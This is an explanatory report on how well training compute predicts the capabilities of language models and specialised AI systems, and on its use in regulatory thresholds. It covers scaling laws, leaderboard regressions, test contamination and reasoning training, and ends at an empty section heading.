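# Training compute as a proxy for AI capabilities in general-purpose models and specialised systems

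## What training compute is and what a proxy must do

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Forecasters use training compute to estimate what an AI system will be able to do, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it to decide which models deserve official scrutiny. Both use it as a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Here the proxy stands in for capability, which is what a system can do on a stated task or set of tasks, as measured by tests.

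People use training compute as a proxy for AI capabilities because the two have long risen together. Epoch AI, a research group whose database covers more than 3,700 models, reports on its overview page *AI scaling* that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. This pattern holds across the field, but a model can still perform worse than one trained with less compute. How much that matters depends on what people use the proxy for.

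### Counting the operations

Most current AI models are neural networks, large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds data through the network, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A language model trains on text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict the next token.

FLOP here means the total number of floating-point operations, regardless of how fast they are performed. An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that rate.

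For language models there is a shortcut. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting the operations per parameter for each token of training text. On the forward pass, which produces the prediction, a parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much, another 4. Hence:

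C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Under the rule, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 5,000 times less. At full speed, the larger job would occupy 33,000 A100 chips for a week, while the smaller one would occupy 16 for three days.

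The rule is accurate enough for most purposes. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations component by component for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. Their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times the rule's estimates. The rule suits "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. It omits operations that grow with the length of text a model handles at once. Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimate about 10^23 FLOP for an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, assuming the chips ran at half of peak speed.

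It is harder to settle which operations to count than how to count them. The European Commission includes fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run, and the generation of private synthetic training data, including samples that developers discard. It accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on broad data, because researchers had fitted their formulas to pre-training alone and because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent in the models they knew. Neither total covers inference compute, the operations that a trained model uses when it answers or acts. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token, so its total inference compute depends on how long users let it run.

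### From compute to loss

Training compute connects to capability through loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the token that comes next. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error or score to its size, data or training compute.

The idea in its present form goes back to two papers. In one, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls along a power law. Each doubling of the parameter count cuts the loss by about 5 per cent, provided there is enough data. For optimally allocated compute, they found an exponent of about 0.05, which means that ten times more compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. Depth and width made little difference at a given model size, which is a large part of why a single compute total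 can stand in for many design choices.

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, at Google's laboratory DeepMind, trained over 400 models and fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the final loss. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which stays above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by a finite amount of training. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, the small model in the earlier example ends at a loss of about 2.33 and the large one at 1.86. Five thousand times more compute lowers the loss by less than half a point because both models are already near the minimum of 1.69.

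DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula to work out that the same compute would produce a better model if it had a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. They tested this by building Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With nearly the same compute as Gopher, Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tests and scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

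For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both equally. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the earlier team's use of the same training schedule for runs of every length.

Such gains are called algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that lower the compute needed for a given result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the compute needed to reach 93 per cent image-recognition accuracy on a standard set of photographs halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Effective compute accounts for this progress by multiplying training compute by a factor for the efficiency of the methods and data. If a new method reaches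 the same loss with half the operations, its effective compute is twice the raw count. The factor depends on which result is matched, and Heim and Koessler found no agreement on which to use.

The form of the law has carried over to new settings better than its constants have. Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of their constants depended on the vocabulary and on how text was split into tokens, and had no "fundamental meaning". *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's data points from a published chart and refitted the formula, obtaining constants of 1.82, 482, 2085, 0.35 and 0.37. It traced the difference from DeepMind's values to rounding and to a fitting program that had stopped too early. Both sets of constants predict a loss of 2.33 for the small example model. For the large one, which is far outside the range of the original experiments,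 the refit predicts 1.93 and DeepMind's constants predict 1.86. That gap of 0.07 is large, given that DeepMind's prediction is only 0.17 above its floor.

A scaling law's fitted constants depend on the data and method as much as on the arithmetic of fitting, so each set applies to one kind of data and one method. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) contrasts two of DeepMind's estimates of the best model size for Gopher's compute budget, 40 billion and 73 billion parameters, which came from different fitting procedures on different collections of web text. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it token by token, follow a law of the same form, but *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) puts their best allocation at 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's.

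### From loss to risk

Governments regulate AI because they worry about harm, not a model's loss. Loss can be used to predict test scores, test scores to predict real-world capability, and capability to predict harm, but each step can introduce error.

Loss predicts test scores less reliably than the smooth curves suggest. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier project and found that scores improved predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others the scores fell as models got better at prediction, rose and then fell, scattered, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. Scoring explains some of this. A mathematics answer is marked right or wrong, so a model can get steadily closer to the right answer for a long time without its score rising. Comparing models with similar losses can also obscure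 a trend. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend, while a second group with a wider spread of losses showed a clearer one. The 39 per cent figure therefore depends partly on how tests are scored and which models are compared, but it is still a reason to be wary of predicting a test score from loss alone.

Loss tracks test performance more consistently when the training data stays the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are snapshots of models saved during training. Models with the same training data and similar loss did about equally well on tests, even when one was a transformer (the standard design) and the other a Mamba model, which has a quite different architecture. Changing the training data shifted the relation between loss and test performance. The relation was clearer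 partly because they measured each model's loss on the correct answers, which changes more smoothly than the share of questions it gets right. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the literature and likewise reports a close match between loss and capability when the training data does not change, but mixed results for formulas that predict test scores directly.

A test score is only a sample of what a system can do. Pilz and colleagues use "performance" for hard measurements such as loss and "capabilities" for the problems a model can solve in the real world, which are harder to quantify and may appear abruptly. Slightly rewording a question can change a score considerably. Developers can choose tests that a model does well on, or make it underperform on tests that would subject it to a rule. A low score also does not prove that a model lacks an ability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates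 that techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and a test of the model without those techniques misses this improvement.

Risk also depends on things that no test of the model can show. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Both depend on how many people have the desire and means to misuse a system, how well institutions cope with an attack, and whether defenders gain as much as attackers. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, and which of them gains more can change while the model stays the same.

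These errors compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links (compute to loss, loss to score, score to capability, capability to risk) had a correlation of 0.9, with independent errors. The correlation from end to end would be 0.9^4, or about 0.66. Heim and Koessler favour using compute in regulation but still call it "a very crude proxy" for risk.

### Three jobs for a proxy

Whether a crude proxy is good enough depends on what it is used for, which might be predicting a particular model's score, ranking models from weaker to stronger, or picking out models worth examining.

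Prediction is the most demanding use of a proxy. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a test of the Chinchilla formula on DeepMind's own data. The formula described the runs well when it was fitted to all of them. When it was fitted only to the runs that used less compute, it poorly predicted the loss of runs with up to 50 times more compute, and the error grew with the gap in compute. This test covered only loss, and predicting test scores brings further problems.

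A proxy used for ranking only has to put models in the right order. Compute does this when the gaps are large. The 70-billion-parameter model would probably outscore the 1-billion-parameter one in a general exam. Compute is less reliable when the gaps are small, as Gopher and Chinchilla showed, and even loss does not always give the right order in those cases. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text and found that which collection looked better depended on the test and on the text they used to measure the loss.

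To pick out models for examination, an official only needs to know whether each one is above or below a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, both example models would still fall on the correct side if the estimate for each were wrong by a factor of five, an error that would make a prediction useless. Closer examination can then clear the false alarms. A compute tier is a range of training compute that carries a level of presumed threat or a set of duties.

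Heim and Koessler argue that training compute should serve as an initial filter and not much more. Crossing a compute threshold would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would decide which safeguards a model needs. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which makes a full assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. In their first-pass ranking of eleven possible measures, compute gets a "medium" for its correlation with risk, lower than loss or capability tests. It gets a "high" for both ease of measurement and difficulty of circumvention, and developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The case for using compute as a filter rests on these grades, which are judgements rather than measurements.

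A filter can still become less useful over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030, so a fixed threshold gives examiners more models to review each year. Missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a safe one, because models below the threshold get no further review. Scattered misses may be tolerable, but if a whole class of dangerous systems needs little compute, the filter will miss all of them, and measuring compute more accurately will not help.

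### General-purpose and specialised systems

Whether such a class exists depends largely on breadth. A general-purpose model trains on broad data and can do many kinds of task. A specialised system trains on data from one domain, or for one task. These are the ends of a range, and a system's place on it depends on the breadth of both its training data and its tasks. A chatbot trained on much of the public web has broad data and many tasks, while a chess program that learns from its own games is narrow in both. A model trained mostly on program code falls between them, because its data is fairly narrow but it has many uses.

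Training compute alone does not determine whether a model is general-purpose or specialised. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech. The Commission does not count it as general-purpose, even though its training used more compute than that of many general-purpose language models.

Broad training data makes compute a better proxy for the capabilities of general-purpose models. Their training text covers most subjects people write about, so a lower loss tends to bring gains on many tests at once, and the odd behaviour of single tests partly averages out. Large developers also use overlapping web text, which partly meets the condition that models train on similar data. Specialised systems have neither advantage. A chess program and a protein model share no training data and no common loss, so nobody can tell from equal FLOP totals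 which of the two is better at its work.

Training compute can be a poor guide to capability even within one field. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) examines models trained on molecules written as text. Their pre-training loss fell as size, data or compute grew, much as in ordinary language models, but their results varied substantially across practical chemistry tasks. A compute threshold based on experience with chatbots can therefore mislead when applied to narrow systems. The transcription model may exceed it but pose no threat, while a small program that excels at one dangerous task may stay far below it.

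## How closely language model scores follow compute

Training compute is most likely to work as a proxy for capability among language models, because they train on overlapping text, their developers report scores on the same tests, and the largest models use many thousands of times more compute than the smallest. If the proxy failed for language models, it would be of little use for chess programs or protein models.

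### A regression on 809 models

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured how much of a model's score comes from compute and how much from better methods, using data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The scores are for MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, adjusted so that random guessing counts as zero. Most come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face tested openly downloadable models under uniform conditions. The team calculated compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. It excluded models with reasoning training because it had no figures for their inference compute.

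A score cannot exceed 100 per cent, so tenfold increases in compute cannot keep adding the same number of points. Mertens and colleagues therefore converted the scores into log-odds. If y is the share of correct answers, the odds are y / (1 − y), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They then fitted this formula:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(C) + period + developer + model

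C is training compute. The period term has one value for each of three release periods, each nine to twelve months long, and captures progress shared across the field. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantages, such as better data or more skilled engineers. The model term captures the variation that compute and the other two terms don't explain.

The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times more compute multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or 2.2. A model that scores 50 per cent has odds of 1. Ten times the compute raises its odds to 2.2, a score of about 69 per cent, and another tenfold increase raises them to 4.9, a score of 83 per cent. The same increase would move a model from 10 to 20 per cent, or from 90 to 95, so the gain in points is largest in the middle of the scale. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.19, so the true value could be between roughly 0.4 and 1.2.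 Ten times the compute could therefore raise a score of 50 per cent to anywhere from 60 to 76.

Dividing any of the other terms by 0.79 gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have the same effect. At equal compute, models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than those from the first, equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. DeepSeek's advantage over small developers was equivalent to using 2.3 times as much compute, and Microsoft's to using about 60 times as much.

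Many of the 809 models are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so their results are not independent, and 770 of the leaderboard's entries derive from just 211 base models. The coefficient is also lower for larger models. When Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from ten major developers at the median compute, it was 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger. At 0.47, ten times more compute raises a model's score from 50 to only 61 per cent. Measurement error may explain part of the drop. Developers of the largest closed models rarely publish their parameter and token counts, so the team relied on outside estimates for 16 models, and random errors in compute flatten the fitted slope.

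### Why 32 per cent and 88 per cent do not conflict

Compute accounts for 32 per cent of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45 per cent among the 122 from major developers. But Mertens and colleagues also attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the score at the frontier to compute, or more precisely 77 per cent for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5, the best of the last.

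These percentages measure different quantities. The 32 per cent is compute's share of the differences in score between models, so it shows how closely compute and score vary together across the whole sample. Developer effects account for another 14 per cent, shared progress for about 7, and the model term for the remaining 47. For the frontier figure, the team added up the terms that make up a single model's score and calculated the share that came from compute.

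The share of the variation in scores that compute explains depends on how widely compute varies among the models. Similarly, age explains little of the variation in height within one school class but most of the difference between a toddler and a teenager, although children grow at the same rate in both comparisons. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, and that everything other than compute scatters them with a standard deviation of 0.79. If the models' compute has a standard deviation of one tenfold step, compute explains half of the variation. It explains 20 per cent if the standard deviation is half a step and 80 per cent if it is two steps, even though the benefit of extra compute is the same in all three samples.

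In the actual data, a model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. The two frontier models were further apart, by a factor of close to 5,000. This difference of 3.7 orders of magnitude added 2.9 to the log-odds of the score. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the model term subtracted 1.3. The total increase was about 2.5, less than the contribution from compute alone, and corresponds to a rise in score from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent.

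The frontier result rests on very few models, including GPT-4.5, whose compute is an outside estimate. GPT-4.5 also has a negative model term, meaning that it did worse than OpenAI's other models would suggest. When Mertens and colleagues removed the models with outside compute estimates, DeepSeek V3 became the top model, with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Compute then contributed 1.5 in log-odds and shared progress 0.7, so compute was still the largest contributor, but by a factor of two instead of four.

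### The spread at equal compute

A proxy also has to distinguish between models whose training compute doesn't differ by a factor of thousands, and the model term matters most in those comparisons. Among the ten major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times more compute-efficient than one at the 10th percentile. This figure accounts for developer and period, so it describes the gap between more and less efficient models from the same company at about the same time.

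A factor of 41 is 1.6 tenfold steps, which corresponds to 1.27 in log-odds. If a typical model at some level of compute scores 50 per cent, the 90th-percentile model scores about 65 and the 10th-percentile model about 35. A score predicted from only compute, company and period would therefore be off by more than about 15 points for one model in five.

The same figures imply that, if the scatter follows a bell curve, a model with twice the compute of another from the same developer and period will outscore it about 63 per cent of the time. This rises to 87 per cent with ten times the compute and about 99 per cent with a hundred times. Models from different developers are harder to rank because differences between developers add to the scatter.

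The highest scores still took the most compute, but modest scores came to need far less, which is the most troublesome change for a compute threshold. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6 per cent with 10^23.1 FLOP. By the end of the period, Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored 18.0 per cent with 10^21.4 FLOP, 50 times less. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have covered only the Google model, despite the similar scores. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed to reach 15 per cent fell by a factor of almost 8,000.

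### Hard mathematics follows compute less closely

After analysing MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with 785 models on MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a set of competition mathematics problems. The efficiency gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro. By the same bell-curve calculation, a model with ten times the compute of another would score higher in mathematics 79 per cent of the time, down from 87 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold gain in compute, up from 7.5-fold. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers had worked specifically on mathematics.

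This is a first sign that a narrower skill follows compute less closely, although compute still made up 73 per cent of the top mathematics score. In a separate Epoch AI analysis, *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain (2025) found a similar pattern when comparing MATH Level 5 with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Below 10^24 FLOP, most models barely beat guessing on GPQA Diamond. Above that, each tenfold increase in compute added about 12 points. On MATH Level 5, a tenfold increase added about 17 points, but the trend was much noisier. The steeper slope suggests that compute helps with mathematics as much as with science. Compute is a worse guide to mathematics scores because other factors, such as targeted training, also strongly affect them.

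### What the best models reach with a given amount of compute

A regulator deciding which models to examine needs to know how capable a model could become with a given amount of compute after its developer or anyone else has fine-tuned it, which an average score does not quite show. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated this directly. It combined about 5,000 existing test results with more than 2,000 new ones and drew a capability boundary for each test, the score that only the top 2 per cent of models with a given training compute exceed. It counted only the pre-training compute of the base model, so all fine-tuned versions of a base model are assigned the same compute.

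The boundary is an S-shaped curve:

q(z) = y0 + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y0 is the floor of the curve, L is the distance from floor to ceiling, and a and b set the curve's position and steepness. The fitting procedure applies a penalty of 0.98 for each unit of distance that a model lies above the curve, but only 0.02 for each unit below it. This pushes the curve up until about 2 per cent of the models lie above it.

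Zhang and colleagues had good reason not to use the highest score at each level of compute, since a single model can distort it. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83 per cent on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next-best version of the same model scored 36. On hard mathematics it scored 48 per cent and the next-best scored 8. A curve through the highest scores would have followed this model, which may have been trained on the test questions. The highest score also tends to rise simply because more people try.

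At 10^24 FLOP, the boundaries were as follows:

| Test | What it covers | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Some early movement |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Rising |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 54% | Stable |
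| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

To test stability, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. On four of the six tests, the share of later models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent, so no more than about 4 per cent scored above it. A curve that is far too high could also pass this check, since it would miss the target by only 2 points even if no model scored above it. The penalty used in fitting can detect this error because it increases as the curve rises further above the models' scores, and it was also stable on these four tests. Averaged over all six tests, the curve missed its target by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

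The curves also held for most of the 2,400 models that the team tested itself, which date up to March 2026. The main exception was mathematics, where the boundary moved upward, mostly at the high-compute end. In a related estimate based on parameters instead of compute, the mathematics boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent between the earliest and latest dates in the data, while the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, rose from 15 to 52 per cent. Parameters are a looser measure than compute, since later models of the same size may have trained on far more text. The table's figure for mathematics is best read as reflecting the methods of one period, some of which involve reasoning training.

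Fine-tuning explains much of the contrast. On MMLU-Pro, base models already scored close to the boundary, so fine-tuning could add little. On mathematics and instruction-following, they scored far below it. Larger models also scored below smaller ones more often before fine-tuning, whereas the best fine-tuned scores rose quite consistently with compute. Compute is therefore a better guide to how well a model can score after fine-tuning than to how well it scores when pre-training ends. However, the boundary describes only the models that people have built and submitted, and Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training could raise it at every level of compute.

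### One common factor behind many tests

A single number such as compute can stand in for general capability only if capabilities tend to rise together, as they do in language models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 4,395 models on 19 tasks, including tracking shuffled objects, spotting sarcasm and counting. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. Kearns then used factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for human intelligence tests, to look for a few hidden scores that could explain the many visible ones. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that the tasks shared.

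Kearns argues that this factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Size explained 47 per cent of the variation in it, even though the analysis used only test scores. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of it remained. Total compute might account for more, because parameter counts leave out the amount of training text. Models may also share strengths that come from good data or careful fine-tuning, which compute does not measure.

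Scores were much less closely linked to size on some tasks than on others. Size explained 52 per cent of the variation on a task about humorous edits to names, but only 12 per cent on one about working out who is lying. Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern when they reduced their six tests to three underlying components, which together accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation. The boundary for the largest component rose clearly with compute, while the other two boundaries stayed almost flat. More compute raises a model's general level but has little to do with whether the model is relatively better at one kind of task than another, so compute only partly indicates whether a model has a particular dangerous skill.

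The common factor persists in newer models, but the effect of compute is harder to separate from that of release date. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve tests, one component accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in scores. In a related analysis, release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Zhu could match compute figures to only 58 models, and for those, compute added little once release date was known. Later models are also larger, so compute and release date provide much the same information. The result is consistent with the earlier point about range, that leading models released around the same time differ too little in compute for it to distinguish them.

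Once someone has tested a model, its test scores are better evidence of its capabilities than its training compute. When Zhu predicted scores on four tests of professional and tool-using work, release timing and scale explained 46 per cent of the variation, while a simple average of the model's other test scores explained 77 per cent.

### Why similar training data matters

Much of the regularity in these results depends on developers training on similar text. Comparisons by Mayilvahanan and colleagues show how much changing the text can shift a model's results at equal compute. They trained Mamba and Llama models, each with about 420 million parameters, on roughly 8 billion tokens. By the usual rule, each run took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. Each run's text came from FineWeb-Edu (web text filtered for educational value), a version of The Pile (a mixture of books, papers, code and web pages) or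 C4 (a general web crawl). The table gives each model's loss on the correct answers to three tests, where lower is better.

| Training text | MMLU: Mamba / Llama | HellaSwag: Mamba / Llama | PIQA: Mamba / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.14 / 2.24 | 3.01 / 3.02 | 3.94 / 3.96 |
| The Pile | 4.51 / 4.46 | 3.23 / 3.26 | 4.14 / 4.18 |
| C4 | 5.04 / 5.33 | 2.94 / 2.95 | 3.73 / 3.76 |

Changing the architecture shifts the loss on MMLU by at most 0.3, while changing the training text shifts it by about 3. The educational text is best for MMLU, but the general web crawl is best for HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. Two models trained with the same total FLOPs can therefore rank differently on different tests, depending on their training text. These models are tiny by current standards. Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw the same pattern across the sizes they tried, but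 none was close to a frontier model.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects training text for its resemblance to chosen tests. Between 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP, existing filtering methods needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much compute to match its results, and training on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much. Selecting text for one test raised the score on that test and often lowered others. These multipliers are small compared with the 41-fold gap between models in the regression, but they come only from changing the selection of general web text, without private data or special training for the task.

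The developer and model terms in the regression capture such differences in data, and they grow relative to the compute term as the data become more specialised. A model trained on text selected for one subject can match a larger general model on that subject while falling behind it on all others.

### Are the tests contaminated or too narrow?

Every result so far depends on test scores, which may be unreliable if models saw the questions during training, a problem known as contamination. The "Benchmaxx" model looks like an extreme case. Contamination of this kind would make small models seem stronger than they are and so weaken the apparent link with compute. Contamination could also strengthen the apparent link if larger models memorise more of their training data. Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination using two mathematics tests. All of the models they compared came out after the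 older test, MATH-500, but only some came out after the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition. If the later models had trained on the AIME questions, they should have done better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted. Across 90 models there was a small shift in that direction, too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.15). This comparison would miss contamination that affected both sets of questions equally.

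Developers often train models on material that resembles a test, such as multiple-choice questions, and this is a more widespread problem than leaked test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared older and newer models on MMLU. Newer models seemed to score higher for the same compute. After the researchers adjusted for training on test-like material, old and new models followed the same compute curve, and scores began to rise at a much smaller scale. Some of the shared progress estimated in the regression may therefore come from such training, although MMLU-Pro is a different test from MMLU.

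Unequal practice also makes model rankings differ from test to test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same fine-tuning for each test before testing it. Guanhua Zhang's summary of the work (2026) reports that without this preparation, the rankings of 61 models on 24 tests had an average agreement of 0.52 on Kendall's scale, where 1 means identical order. At that level, two tests rank a given pair of models in opposite orders about a quarter of the time. With equal preparation, the rankings were much more alike. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect for two sets of mathematics problems, using a method that needs no training data for the task.

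These findings support compute as a measure of a model's potential, since scores follow compute more closely once every model has had the same practice. They give less support for using compute to judge a particular model, because practice takes little compute compared with pre-training, and someone who wants a model for one purpose will naturally train it for that purpose.

Old tests can fail to show any link between compute and scores. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that extra compute eventually brought little or no gain on any test except MMLU. They suspect that the tests had become too easy or had leaked. Among leading closed models, they found that scores rose clearly with compute on GPQA Diamond but not on MATH Level 5. Once most strong models score near the maximum on a test, it cannot show further differences between them.

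The criticism that the tests are too narrow is harder to dismiss, because their scores could agree either because models have a broad general ability or because the tests are too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variation in ten common tests across 156 models, and treats this overlap as a weakness of current testing. However, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), scores on MMLU-Pro and on HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation of only 0.04, though few models had taken both. Zhu's four work-related tests correlated with academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, which suggests that the common factor extends beyond exam questions. But all four are still leaderboard tests, and Zhu did not check them against independent assessments of professional work.

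## How reasoning training and distillation loosen the link

The regression on 809 models excluded models with reasoning training, which now have the highest scores on general tests. When the European Union was drafting its AI Act, pre-training took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 analysis by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Total training compute was therefore almost the same as the compute used in pre-training, the stage that scaling laws describe.

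The writers name three changes that have made total training compute a worse proxy for capability: different kinds of operations add different amounts of capability, some useful compute isn't counted, and tools and inference compute add capability after training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) had already warned that laws built around the scale of pre-training would fit reasoning models badly.

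### What reasoning training adds

Reasoning training usually relies on reinforcement learning. The model writes out the steps and answer to a problem, for example in mathematics. A program or another model scores the answer, and training adjusts the parameters to make steps that lead to good answers more likely. After many rounds, the model tends to write longer solutions, check them and start again when an approach fails.

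The first gains from reasoning training were large for the compute involved. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and its reasoning model o1 scored 77 per cent in 2024. On MATH Level 5, GPT-4o scored 50 per cent and o1 scored 95 per cent. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated that the extra training used less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Both that figure and the assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o are guesses. If both are right, the gain is far above the usual trend. In Denain's analysis, GPQA Diamond scores rose about 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, 10 per cent more compute would add half a point, and a gain of 29 points would take about 260 times as much compute.

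DeepSeek's R1-Zero offers a cleaner comparison, because the scores come from one model at different points in its training. It scored 10 per cent on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, when reinforcement learning began, and 71 per cent after 8,000 steps. The reinforcement learning used an estimated one-fifth as much compute as pre-training. Newer models have since surpassed these scores.

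Giving reasoning operations more weight in the total would not fix the proxy, because the same number of operations is worth more on a strong base model than on a weak one. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes a programming model that the software company Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It reports that lower loss before reinforcement learning led to better results afterwards.

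Reasoning training is also taking up a growing share of training compute. In 2025 its compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At those rates it would go from 1 per cent of pre-training compute to an equal amount within roughly a year. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same base model, and that post-training then used more compute than pre-training had. Once the two stages are equal, tripling reinforcement learning doubles total training compute. Some of the mismatch between compute and capability is therefore specific to the period when reasoning training was new and used little compute. More reinforcement learning was still producing major gains in January 2026, according to the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) in *RL Environments and RL for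 Science*.

### Compute spent after training

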